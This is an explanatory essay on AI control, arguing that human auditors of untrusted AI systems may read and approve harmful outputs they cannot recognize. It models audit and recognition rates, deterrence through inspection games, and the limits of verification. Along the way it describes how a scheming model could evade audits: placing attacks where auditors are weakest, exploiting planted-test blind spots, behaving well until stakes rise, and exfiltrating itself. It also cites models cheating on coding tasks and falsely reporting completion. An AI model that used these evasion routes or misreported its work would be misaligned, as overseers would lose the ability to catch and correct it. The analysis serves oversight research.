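# Harmful AI actions that human auditors cannot recognize

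## What an audit of AI work does and what it can fail to see

In AI safety, an audit is an inspection of an AI system's output by a qualified person, who decides whether it is harmful. The output may be code, a proof, a paper, a dataset, or a log of the system's actions. Audits matter most when the model is untrusted, meaning that its developers cannot rule out that it is working against them. Audits rest on the assumption, usually unstated, that someone who looks hard enough at harmful work will see the harm. This assumption can fail when the model knows more than the auditor about the subject. Even an expert may then read all of a harmful output carefully and approve it.

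An unrecognizable attack is a deliberately harmful output that a competent auditor, given time and access, still judges harmless. Three kinds of harm are the main worry. The first is a novel exploit, a security hole that depends on knowledge the code's reviewers lack. The second is sabotage of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and tests whether they do. A company misled by sabotaged research may trust a dangerous system. The third is an experimental report that can lead readers to believe something false even though every number in it is genuine.

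### Why developers use models they do not trust

The label "untrusted" describes the evidence about a model, and that evidence rarely settles whether the model is aligned. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced system is aligned, since that would mean putting it where it could do serious damage to see what it does. Developers instead rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it shows about alignment. A perfectly well-behaved model could therefore stay untrusted for years, and refusing to use it would mean losing the useful work it could do in that time.

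Major AI developers already use AI to write most of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure covers code that went into production. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code.

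Research is harder to count than code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the six-level scale that Anthropic borrowed from the research group Epoch AI, leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises. The AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, and it did not run without people in any of the measured areas. The 26% figure should be treated with some caution and itself audited, because Claude agents both selected the roughly 15,000 activities behind it and rated them, according to *Inteligența artificială își face urmași* (Vlădescu, 2026).

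OpenAI reports its agents' success rates by how long the tasks would take a human. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November update with the same title estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

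The companies reported all of these numbers themselves, and Anthropic says that counting lines of code overstates the gain in productivity. But the raw line count closely approximates the amount of code to audit, because somebody has to read the useless lines too.

### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with the developer choosing which outputs to check, either at random or by picking those that matter most or look suspicious. The auditor then reads each output, runs it if it is code, checks the data behind it, and perhaps asks the model to explain a passage. The auditor judges the output harmful or harmless, and can be wrong in either direction. Somebody then acts on the verdict by letting the work through, repairing it or blocking it. A harmful output also gives the developer reason to distrust the model and recheck its earlier work, while a run of clean audits is a reason to give it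 more freedom.

Anthropic's automated monitoring sends very few transcripts to human reviewers. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor passes or blocks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagged share as one or two transcripts per thousand. Together, the figures imply that about one transcript in every one or two million reaches a person this way. Engineers also see plenty of agents' work in the ordinary course of using it, so people see far more than these transcripts. Still, this route misses harm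 that raises no suspicion, because it selects only transcripts that look suspicious.

When a reviewer wrongly judges an output harmless, the damage extends beyond that output. The work goes into use with the reviewer's approval, and the developer counts the episode in the model's favour. If the developer also trains the model on human verdicts, the training rewards work that fooled the reviewer. Bowkis and colleagues expect such training to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

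### Unread, skimmed, or read and approved

An audit can miss harm because nobody read the output, because the auditor read it in a hurry, or because the auditor read it closely and saw nothing wrong. Only the third is strictly a failure of recognition, but the other two are common enough to make it hard to detect.

Some people at the laboratories say openly that they barely read code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Reviewers also hurry because there is so much to read. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's study of its own staff, gives the company's estimate that on some teams reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. By August, the Claude agents were running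 for six times as many hours as the people directing them. People also check less carefully when a machine is usually right, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

The early literature treated the difficulty of auditing AI work as a shortage of time. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans an office. Its trainers want a result that would please a user who inspected it in detail for a few hours. They cannot spend that long on every training example, so they rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper called this problem scalable oversight. It assumed that detailed inspections give the right verdict and that the only difficulty is doing enough of them. On this view, a robot that swept the mess under the rug would gain nothing in the end, because the occasional detailed inspection would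 lower its score.

Six years later, the meaning of "scalable oversight" had shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defined the term as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. Under this definition, even a thorough human check can be wrong. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists two difficulties under scalable oversight: frequent human checking is expensive, and some work is too complex for people to evaluate. Today the term mostly means methods that help weaker judges supervise systems more capable than themselves. From 2023 onward, research on AI control added the assumption that the model may be actively trying to get past its developers' safeguards.

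Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems can produce work that experts can't understand. This is probably right for most code in 2026, and it explains why their proposal tests whether the people responsible understand the work at all. But the two problems call for different remedies. A company can deal with volume by slowing down, hiring reviewers or reading a sample. None of these helps an auditor who has read the work closely and still doesn't understand it. AI work also probably won't exceed expert understanding in every field at the same time.

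### More capable than the auditor at what?

A model can be far better than its auditor at one kind of work and much worse at another. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped up the code by a factor of about 52. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to speed it up by a factor of four. Both figures depend on how inefficient the starting code was, but the human and the model started with the same code.

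Models are less consistent at choosing what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong track, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's move 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been a good one, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. OpenAI also found uneven performance within engineering. Its agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run and at 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users.

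An auditor might see at once that an experiment was not worth running, but have no idea why the code that ran it is so fast. To carry out an attack that the auditor can't recognize, an AI needs an advantage over the auditor only in the area where the harm lies.

The gap can also widen because human reviewers lose skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions correctly, while the leading model of 2026 answers about 94%, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Its main argument is that reviewers keep their skill by doing the work, which the AI system now does. A lawyer who has spent two years checking machine-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

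### Five grades of failure

Suppose an AI changes the program that saves copies of a model during training. It describes the change as a speed-up, and saving does get faster, but the change also lets an outsider read the saved copies. How hard this weakness is to find depends on where it is and who reviews the change.

1. The auditor would see the harm with more time. One rarely used route through the program skips the check on who may read the files. The auditor followed the main route and ran the tests. Another afternoon would have turned up the gap.
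2. Only another specialist would see it. Every line does what an engineer who knows storage systems expects. The weakness comes from the way the new code interacts with the encryption, and a cryptographer would stop at it within minutes. Another week would do little for the storage engineer.
3. The auditor sees it once somebody points it out. Two ordinary features are dangerous in combination, and nobody has thought of them together before, so no specialist is on the lookout. Yet two sentences of explanation are enough, and the auditor can confirm them on the spot.
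4. The auditor cannot follow the explanation. The weakness rests on mathematics that nobody on the staff knows. A demonstration might still persuade: if somebody uses the weakness to read a protected file, the auditor learns that it exists without learning why.
5. Nothing available to the auditor distinguishes the change from harmless work. It does damage only because of a flaw in a supplier's equipment, which the auditor has no means of examining. With sound equipment the identical text would be an honest speed-up. The position resembles that of a guard whose camera shows a diamond in its vault whether or not a thief has taken it.

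If an auditor would recognize a harm given more time, the problem is closer to hasty reading than to a failure of recognition. If the right specialist would catch it, the company can hire one, but it may not know which specialist it needs. An assistant who can point to the right line helps most when the auditor needs only a hint. A hint is not enough when the auditor cannot follow the explanation, and reading cannot reveal a harm that leaves no trace in anything the auditor can examine.

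A weakness can also change grade. One that nobody had thought of becomes ordinary professional knowledge once somebody publishes it. The auditor cannot tell which grade applies, because in all five cases the change seems fine.

### Attacks and honest mistakes

Much of this applies to a model with no bad intentions. Bowkis and colleagues call a model scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden aim. They set aside sabotage by such models and argue that honest research agents could also leave a company confident in a dangerous system, through errors that nobody notices. Some of these errors would be ones a human researcher is unlikely to make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. An auditor could not tell from the file name alone whether the agent was careless or wanted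 the other model to pass.

Misbehaviour by an AI can also be more than an honest mistake without involving a hidden long-term aim. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples.

Attacks differ from mistakes mainly in where they occur. A model makes mistakes where it happens to be weak, and these are often harmless or obvious, whereas an attacker chooses a place where the damage is large and the auditor is weak. A reviewer's record on ordinary bugs therefore probably overstates their chance of catching an attack, though training on human approval narrows the gap by removing the mistakes that reviewers notice.

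The auditor should reject a harmful change whether it was a mistake or an attack, but the distinction affects what the developer does next. Fixing the code is enough after a mistake, but after an attack the developer also has to review everything else the model has written, including all the work that earlier audits approved.

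## How protection falls when auditors miss what they read

Three rates determine how much protection audits give. The audit rate, *a*, is the share of outputs that auditors inspect. The recognition rate, *r*, is the share of inspected harmful outputs that auditors judge harmful. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of inspected harmless outputs that auditors judge harmful. A company can look up *a* in its records but not *r*, because the records don't distinguish harmful outputs that auditors approved from harmless ones.

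### Repeated attacks

If the developer picks outputs to audit at random, an attack fails only when an auditor both reads the output and recognizes the harm, which happens with probability *ar*.

Let *N* be the number of attacks that the model can expect to get through before the first catch. With probability *ar* the auditor catches the very first attack, and the count is zero. Otherwise one attack has succeeded and the model faces the same odds again. So *N* = (1 − *ar*)(1 + *N*), and solving for *N* gives:

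*N* = (1 − *ar*) / *ar*

The rates in this table are invented, as an illustration.

| Audit rate *a* | Recognition rate *r* | Chance of catching one attack | Expected successes before the first catch | Chance that a single attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 4.6 | 82% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.2% | 499 | 99.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 99 | 99% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 0.1 | 10% |

When auditors recognize only 1% of the attacks they read, reading all of the output instead of a fifth cuts successful attacks from 499 to 99. This takes five times the work, and the company is still far worse off than one that reads a fifth of the output and understands it. However much the company reads, its chance of catching an attack can't exceed 1%.

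The formula treats attacks as independent, which probably overstates how much protection auditing gives. A model that has found one kind of harm the auditor can't see will tend to use it again. Suppose, again for illustration, that *r* is either 90% or 1% for the kind of attack the model has found, and that the developer thinks the two equally likely. With a fifth of outputs audited, putting the average *r* of 45.5% into the formula gives about 10 successes. But *r* is actually one value or the other, so the expected number is the average of 4.6 successes at 90% and 499 at 1%, which is about 252. An average recognition rate can therefore look reassuring even when most of the expected damage comes from the case where recognition is low.

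The first catch may also help auditors find fewer earlier attacks than the developer hopes. At a recognition rate of 1%, auditors who reread all of the model's earlier work would find about five of the 499 attacks. They would find many more if the first catch taught them what to look for, which is likely if they only needed a hint but unlikely if they never followed the explanation.

### One attack that cannot be undone

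Counting successful attacks before the first catch makes sense only if the developer can recover from each one. If a model sends a copy of itself to a server outside the company, catching its next attack doesn't bring the copy back. In that case, the relevant figure is the chance that a single attack succeeds, 1 − *ar*, shown in the last column of the table.

A company that audits a fifth of its AI's outputs and recognizes 90% of the harm it reads would stop a series of small thefts after four or five on average, but would let through 82% of irreversible attacks. Reading every output that could do permanent damage, before it takes effect, would lower that figure to 10%. If the auditors recognized only 1% of the harm, the same change would lower it from 99.8% to 99%. A developer with good auditors therefore has good reason to have them read all the work that could do permanent damage, while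 a developer with poor auditors would gain almost nothing by doing so.

### When a flag carries no information

An auditor who flags everything has a recognition rate *r* of 100%, but also a false alarm rate *f* of 100%, so the audit is worthless. An audit's value depends on how far *r* exceeds *f*, and this gap has an upper limit.

An auditor's impression of an output is everything they take in about it: the text as far as they can follow it, the test results, and the model's explanation. For any group of impressions, we can compare the share of harmful outputs that fall into it with the share of harmless outputs that do. The largest difference between these shares, over all possible groups, is the statistical distance (or total variation distance) between harmful and harmless work as the auditor perceives it.

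Any rule the auditor follows flags some group of impressions and passes the rest. The recognition rate *r* is how often harmful outputs fall into the flagged group, and the false alarm rate *f* is how often harmless ones do. So *r* − *f* is the difference between these rates for one group, and it can't exceed the largest difference for any group. Tossing a coin in doubtful cases doesn't raise this limit, since it only averages over several rules.

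In an invented example, 90% of harmless outputs look fine to an auditor, 9% look slightly odd and 1% look alarming. For harmful outputs, the shares are 80%, 15% and 5%. An auditor who flags only the alarming outputs catches 5% of harmful ones (*r*) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (*f*). Flagging the odd ones too raises these rates to 20% and 10%, and flagging everything raises both to 100%. The gap between *r* and *f* is 4 percentage points under the first rule, 10 under the second and 0 under the third, and no rule based on these impressions does better than 10. Telling the auditor to be stricter changes the number of flags but doesn't make the auditor better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. To widen the maximum gap, the auditor needs different impressions, for example from running the code or from a colleague who can follow the mathematics. The attacker can partly influence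 how often each impression occurs, and will prefer harmful outputs that leave the same impressions as ordinary work.

When *r* equals *f*, a flagged output is no more likely to be harmful than any other. Suppose auditors read 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and flag 5% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. They flag 5 harmful outputs and 4,995 harmless ones, so one flagged output in 1,000 is harmful, the same proportion as in the full set. If the auditors recognized 90% of the harmful outputs at the same false alarm rate, about one flag in 57 would be right. Most flags would still be wrong, but each would be a decent reason to check the output again.

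Uninformative flags block some harm if the company discards everything flagged, but they also block the same share of its good work. The company could get the same result without paying auditors by discarding outputs at random. If it investigates flagged outputs instead of discarding them, and the investigators perceive no more than the auditors did, they will probably release the harmful outputs along with the others. The formula for expected successes counts these chance flags as catches, so at very low recognition rates it can overstate protection, even though the protection it predicts is already low.

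### What clean audits prove

Developers want to use a run of clean audits as evidence that a model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on *r*.

Let *h* be the share of outputs that are harmful. A randomly chosen audit turns up harm with probability *hr*, so the chance of *n* clean audits in a row is (1 − *hr*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of *h* that would make the observed record less than 5% likely. For a large *n*, that leaves *hr* below roughly 3/*n*, and therefore:

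*h* < 3 / (*nr*)

If 3,000 audits find no harm and auditors recognize all harm, the rate of harm is below about 0.1%. If auditors recognize only 1% of harm, the bound rises to about 10%, and they would need 300,000 clean audits to bring it back to 0.1%. If they recognize one harmful output in 1,000, the bound reaches 100%, because even a model whose every output was an attack would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 audits. If nobody knows what share of harm auditors recognize, the clean audits set no limit on the rate, because that share could be very low.

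Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs are attacks. If auditors recognize every attack they read, the chance that 3,000 audits all come back clean is less than one in ten trillion. If they recognize only 1% of attacks, the chance is 74%. A harmless model would always produce a clean record (leaving false alarms aside), so at that recognition rate a clean record barely helps to tell a harmful model from a harmless one.

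Even in the good case, a rate of 0.1% is 1,000 harmful outputs in every million, and the bound covers only the period that the auditors sampled. A model that behaves well until the stakes are high enough would pass all 3,000 audits because none of the outputs they checked would be harmful.

### Why tests with planted harm overstate recognition

The obvious way to measure *r* is to slip outputs known to be harmful into the auditors' queue and count how many they find. If they find 45 out of 50, the estimate of *r* is 90%.

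This is a fair estimate for the kind of harm that the testers planted, but testers can plant only what they can devise. They are usually colleagues of the auditors, with much the same training, and a weakness that nobody on the staff could think of won't be among the 50. Outside specialists widen the range, but only to what some human specialist already knows. The developer could ask the untrusted model to write the planted attacks, but would then have to trust that the model used its best ideas.

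An average recognition rate across kinds of harm can overstate protection, because an attacker looks for the kind that auditors are worst at recognizing. Suppose a test plants equal numbers of outputs from ten kinds of harm, and auditors recognize nine kinds 98% of the time and the tenth 18% of the time, for an average of 90%. A model that can identify this weakness will use the tenth kind, so the company's real recognition rate against it is 18%. If the company audits a fifth of outputs, the model will succeed about 27 times on average before it is first caught, compared with 4.6 times at a 90% recognition rate. Five planted outputs of each kind would hardly be enough to reveal the weakness with any confidence, and recognition could be even worse for a kind missing from the test.

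Another method estimates the total number of flaws by comparing two auditors who read the same material. If, for example, auditors A and B each find 20 flaws and 16 are the same, B has found 80% of the flaws A found. If B also found 80% of all flaws, there are about 25 in total. The method works when the two auditors miss flaws independently. If there are another 30 flaws that neither can recognize, the counts don't change, so the estimate stays at 25.

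I think planted tests are still useful because a bad result is informative. Auditors who miss half of what their own colleagues devised are unlikely to do better against a more knowledgeable attacker. The detection rate in a planted test is best treated as a rough upper bound on *r*, as is the rate at which experts find known errors in experiments.

### When auditing deters

So far we have taken the rate of attack as given. But an AI that expects an audit may decide not to attack, in which case even imperfect auditing could prevent a great deal of harm. Game theorists have studied this kind of deterrence since the early days of arms control, using models called inspection games. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody tries to hide them from the inspector.

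Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. He pointed out that the inspected party may tamper with the pool of items being sampled to make detection less likely. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), covers later applications, including financial auditing, and presents inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing. Avenhaus and colleagues explain that the test becomes a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a violation.

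The condition for deterrence takes one line to derive. Suppose a violator gains *G* if the violation succeeds and loses *L* if the inspector catches it, while obeying the rules brings neither gain nor loss. Violating then brings (1 − *ar*)*G* − *arL* on average, which is negative only if

*ar* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Avenhaus and Krieger prove this result for an inspector who spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, when both sides settle their plans in advance. Since *a* can't exceed 1, *r* alone must be greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). Below that level, a violator profits on average even when it knows it will be inspected.

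In their example, a night watchman works a twelve-hour shift. A burglary takes a quarter of an hour, about as long as one round of the building, so the night has 48 periods. If the burglar would lose three times what he stands to gain, and the watchman always notices him when they cross paths, the threshold for deterring him is a quarter of the periods, or 12 rounds a night. If we change the example so that the watchman notices a burglar in front of him only half the time, he needs 24 rounds. If he notices fewer than one in four, even patrolling all night won't deter the burglar.

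Rearranging the condition gives *L*/*G* > (1 − *ar*)/*ar*. The right-hand side is the expected number of successes before the first catch, so the penalty has to exceed everything the violator expects to gain before being caught. At the invented rates in the table, a company that audits a fifth of outputs and recognizes 1% of the harm in them would need a penalty 499 times the gain. If it audited every output, the penalty would need to be 99 times the gain.

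More frequent inspection can sometimes make up for weaker inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger work through a case from nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors check seals and want to detect a violation within half a year on average. If they make one visit between the regular inspections, they must check 84 seals out of 100. With two visits they can check 50 each time, and a third visit lowers that only to 46. This trade works because inspectors can recognize a tampered seal when they check it, so checking more seals raises the chance of detection on each visit. An auditor who doesn't understand the harmful line of code gets no such benefit from reading more lines.

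Inspection protects less when the violator can watch the inspector and wait. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses Dresher's game in this form and assumes that an inspector always catches a violation in a period he inspects (*r* = 1). With two periods, one inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain, the inspector should inspect in the first period only one time in three. Once he has used his inspection, the violator can act freely in the second period. The violator also acts in the first period one time in three, and over the whole game violates about 56% of the time. If the inspector can publicly commit to his random schedule, the violator obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

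Avenhaus and Krieger extended this game to inspectors who can miss a violation even when they inspect it. As long as *r* is above the same threshold *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is one half if penalty and gain are equal, the violator still holds back some of the time. Below the threshold, the violator always acts and picks the period at random, and the inspector's best plan is to spread the inspections evenly. Neither plan then depends on the penalty or the exact recognition rate. Avenhaus and Krieger were surprised that a slight change in the detection rate could alter the solution so completely.

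False alarms raise the recognition rate needed for deterrence, since a party that may be penalized even when it behaves has less reason to behave. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes a cost *C* to the honest party for each false alarm. If the inspector examines everything, deterrence requires *r* to be at least (*G* + *Cf*)/(*G* + *L*). If, for example, the penalty *L* is three times the gain *G*, *C* equals *G*, and the false alarm rate *f* is 20%, the recognition rate needed rises from 25% to 30%. If *C* equals *L*, an auditor who flags harmful and harmless work equally often can't deter violations with any penalty unless they flag everything, and even that only makes the party indifferent between violating and behaving.

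These results apply only partly to AI. We have a fairly clear idea of what sanctions mean to a state or a burglar. A developer can retrain a model, restrict it or shut it down, but nobody knows how much any of these would deter an untrusted model. A model that expects to be retrained anyway has little to lose from being caught. The gain from a single irreversible success might also be larger than any loss the developer can threaten. So I trust the negative result, that no amount of auditing deters below a certain recognition rate, more than any calculation that a given audit rate is enough.

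### Where wrong verdicts go next

Wrong verdicts can also spread when a company builds or tests its automated monitors on them.

Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Its auditors recognize 10 of the 100 and raise no false alarms. The company trains an automated monitor on these verdicts, and the monitor learns to agree with the auditors on every output. Its accuracy measured against the verdicts is 100%, but it catches only 10 of the 100 harmful outputs.

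Now suppose a better monitor catches 60 of the 100 harmful outputs and also raises no false alarms. Its verdicts differ from the auditors' on 50 outputs, so its measured accuracy is 99.5%. Those 50 correct flags count as false alarms, which makes five out of six of its flags seem wrong. A company that selects monitors by how often they agree with auditors will choose the one that misses 90% of the harmful outputs. If it keeps the better monitor but adjusts it to reduce the apparent false alarms, it trains the monitor to miss the harmful outputs that the auditors missed.

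A monitor that copies an auditor's judgment still helps because it reads everything. This raises the audit rate to 100% at little cost, and at a recognition rate of 10% it reduces the expected successes from 49 (with a fifth of outputs audited) to 9. But the monitor doesn't provide a second opinion. Two auditors who each recognize 10% of harm, and whose mistakes are independent, would together catch 19%, while an auditor and a monitor that copies the auditor's judgment catch only 10%. A low rate of blocked actions is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and we can't tell from that figure alone whether the model rarely does harm or the monitor rarely recognizes it.

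Companies also tend to audit less after clean verdicts. Two hypothetical companies that have each seen 3,000 clean audits might reasonably cut their audit rates from 20% to 5% and move the auditors to other work. If the first company's auditors recognize 90% of the harmful actions they audit, the expected number of successful attacks before the first catch rises from 4.6 to about 21. If the second company's auditors recognize 1%, it rises from 499 to 1,999.

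Approved work also becomes the standard for later work. Programmers copy code that has passed review, and auditors learn what normal code looks like from existing code. Once a harmful pattern has passed review a few times, it looks normal, and the next auditor has even less reason to question it.

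## When a harmful output is harder to check than to make

How far recognition rates fall as models improve depends partly on whether checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. If checking is much easier, an auditor can supervise a model much more capable than they are, but otherwise they start missing harmful outputs as soon as the model becomes more capable than they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot check an AI's plan if it is powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. Such a plan must rely on knowledge that the AI has and people lack, since otherwise they could carry it out without the AI. Without that knowledge, they can't trace everything the plan will do. He concluded that an AI whose plans people can fully follow in advance must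 be much weaker than they are in the relevant field. He gave the example of a person in the thirteenth century who could study the correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses physics that nobody knew at the time.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", saying that in almost every field of research and development it is far easier to verify a result than to come up with one. This was one short point in a long list, given mostly without argument.

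Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly talking about different outputs. Yudkowsky meant a single decisive plan that takes effect in the world. Christiano rejects the idea that safety depends on any one decisive act, and expects AI systems to help through many ordinary contributions, including to alignment research. A reviewer is more likely to check a single research idea correctly than a plan to change the world.

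But the record of research and development may overstate how well people can check work, because engineers often find out that a design is bad when the machine breaks. Christiano himself says in the same essay that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures won't force them to solve it in time. He adds that some of the biggest questions will need careful reasoning instead of trial and error. Reviewers get the least help from experience on those questions.

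### Problems with solutions that are easy to check

The intuition that checking is easier than making has a counterpart in computer science, in the problem of deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. For a map of 50 countries, there are 3⁵⁰ ways to assign the colours, or more than 700 billion trillion. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but nobody knows one that stays fast on every map as the maps get larger. Checking a map that has already been coloured only requires looking at each border once.

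NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can answer quickly without any such evidence. Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

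A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. Citing the belief that P and NP differ as evidence that AI outputs are easier to check than to make is therefore close to circular. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether an AI system's work resembles the problems in NP.

Even with the map, only one of the two answers is easy to check. A single valid colouring proves that three colours are enough. Proving that they are not enough means ruling out all 3⁵⁰ assignments, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every such map. "This code does nothing harmful" is a claim of the second kind, because it covers everything the code might do.

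### Programs that no general method can check

For some properties, it is easy to make an example that has the property but impossible to check for it in general. The standard case is whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running forever. A program that prints a word and stops is easy to write, but no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program halts.

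The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If a perfect halting checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict. The program would loop forever if the verdict was "halts" and stop if the verdict was "runs forever". Either verdict would be wrong, so no perfect checker can exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. It applies to any property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs and that some programs have and others lack. No checker can, for every program, correctly determine whether it has such a property.

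No checker can always tell whether a program will print a company's secret key, because such a checker could also tell whether any program halts, which is impossible. To find out whether some program X halts, a programmer could write a new program that runs X, discards X's output, and then prints the key. The new program prints the key only if X halts, so checking whether it prints the key would show whether X halts.

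But an auditor can ask a program's author for evidence, and doesn't need a method that works for every program. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a moment, but there is no known fast way to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. If the author supplies the two primes, this becomes easy to check. An untrusted author could withhold the primes but couldn't fake them, because the multiplication would come out wrong.

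When a question is fixed in advance, such as whether a particular map can be coloured with three colours, checking the answer is never harder than finding it, provided the checker is as capable as the producer and can work it out again. This argument fails when the producer picks the example, for instance by multiplying two primes and showing only the product. It also doesn't apply to an auditor who is less capable than the model. That auditor has to rely on evidence that the output is harmless, and for most kinds of work nobody knows what such evidence would look like.

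### One working example against every possible input

Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as input, and exactly one value makes it leak a file. Somebody who knows that value can demonstrate the leak in a second. There are about 18 billion billion possible values, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, and a million random tests would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding the leak.

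The strongest reason for optimism about checking is that an auditor who can't find a flaw may still be able to confirm it once another person or AI system has found it. Even if the auditor can't follow the explanation, a working attack proves that the flaw exists. Defenders of this view point to contests in which programmers hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code. Lay readers can often see the trick soon after somebody points it out. The defenders argue that if flaws that auditors can't recognize even after a good explanation were common, it should be possible to produce some.

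Sceptics answer that people would rarely notice such flaws, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence against them. This is true of flaws that nobody can recognize, but some flaws are only harder to recognize than others. Researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm after somebody points them out, then ten hours, then a hundred, and see how quickly examples become scarce. Software is a good place to do this because a successful attack shows that a flaw is real.

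Finding and fixing flaws also never proves that none remain. A programmer can keep repairing the flaws an AI assistant points out until the assistant finds no more, but the code may still contain flaws the assistant cannot detect. Defenders have to cover the whole program because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw.

Some harms also can't be demonstrated safely. To tell whether a plan is the first half of an attempt to seize power, auditors would need to know what the model would do next and how it would react to whatever people did in response. They can't let the plan run to find out and then undo the result. A false conclusion about whether a model is trustworthy is hard to expose for a similar reason, because the test that would settle the question might itself be the disaster auditors want to prevent.

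Peer review is a common example in debates about whether checking is easier than making. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, but only because reviewers are allowed to miss some mistakes. If reviewers were put to death for any mistake they missed, hardly anyone would agree to review. The usual reply is that nobody would write papers under that penalty either, and that people will delegate work if they have a decent chance of catching fraud. That is enough for harms that a developer can survive and learn from, but not for a single irreversible attack.

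### Rejecting whatever is not plainly safe

An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by refusing to judge hard cases. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but a checker can still accept some safe programs and send back everything else, including many other safe programs.

Programmers already restrict what can be written to make it easier to check. In a programming language where every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, every program halts, so nobody needs to solve the halting problem. Checking arbitrary HTML, the language of web pages, for hidden scripts is also hard, so many websites limit visitors' posts to a small formatting language that can't express scripts. Both restrictions rule out some things users might legitimately want to do. Proofs that a computer can check are restricted even more strictly.

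Rejecting every change that isn't plainly safe raises the false alarm rate *f*. In a hypothetical example, a model submits 1,000 changes to a program, 10 of which are harmful. The auditor accepts 300 as plainly safe, including one of the harmful changes, and sends back the other 700. The recognition rate *r* is 90%, but *f* is about 70%. The company has to do without most of the model's harmless work or pay to have it rewritten in a simpler form.

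Auditors who reject any work they can't understand will probably also reject some of the best work. An auditor who insisted on understanding every line of Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up might have had to accept a smaller one. How much would be lost is uncertain, because people can often understand ideas they would never have had themselves. Yudkowsky's argument implies a large loss and Christiano's a modest one, and the size probably varies a lot between fields.

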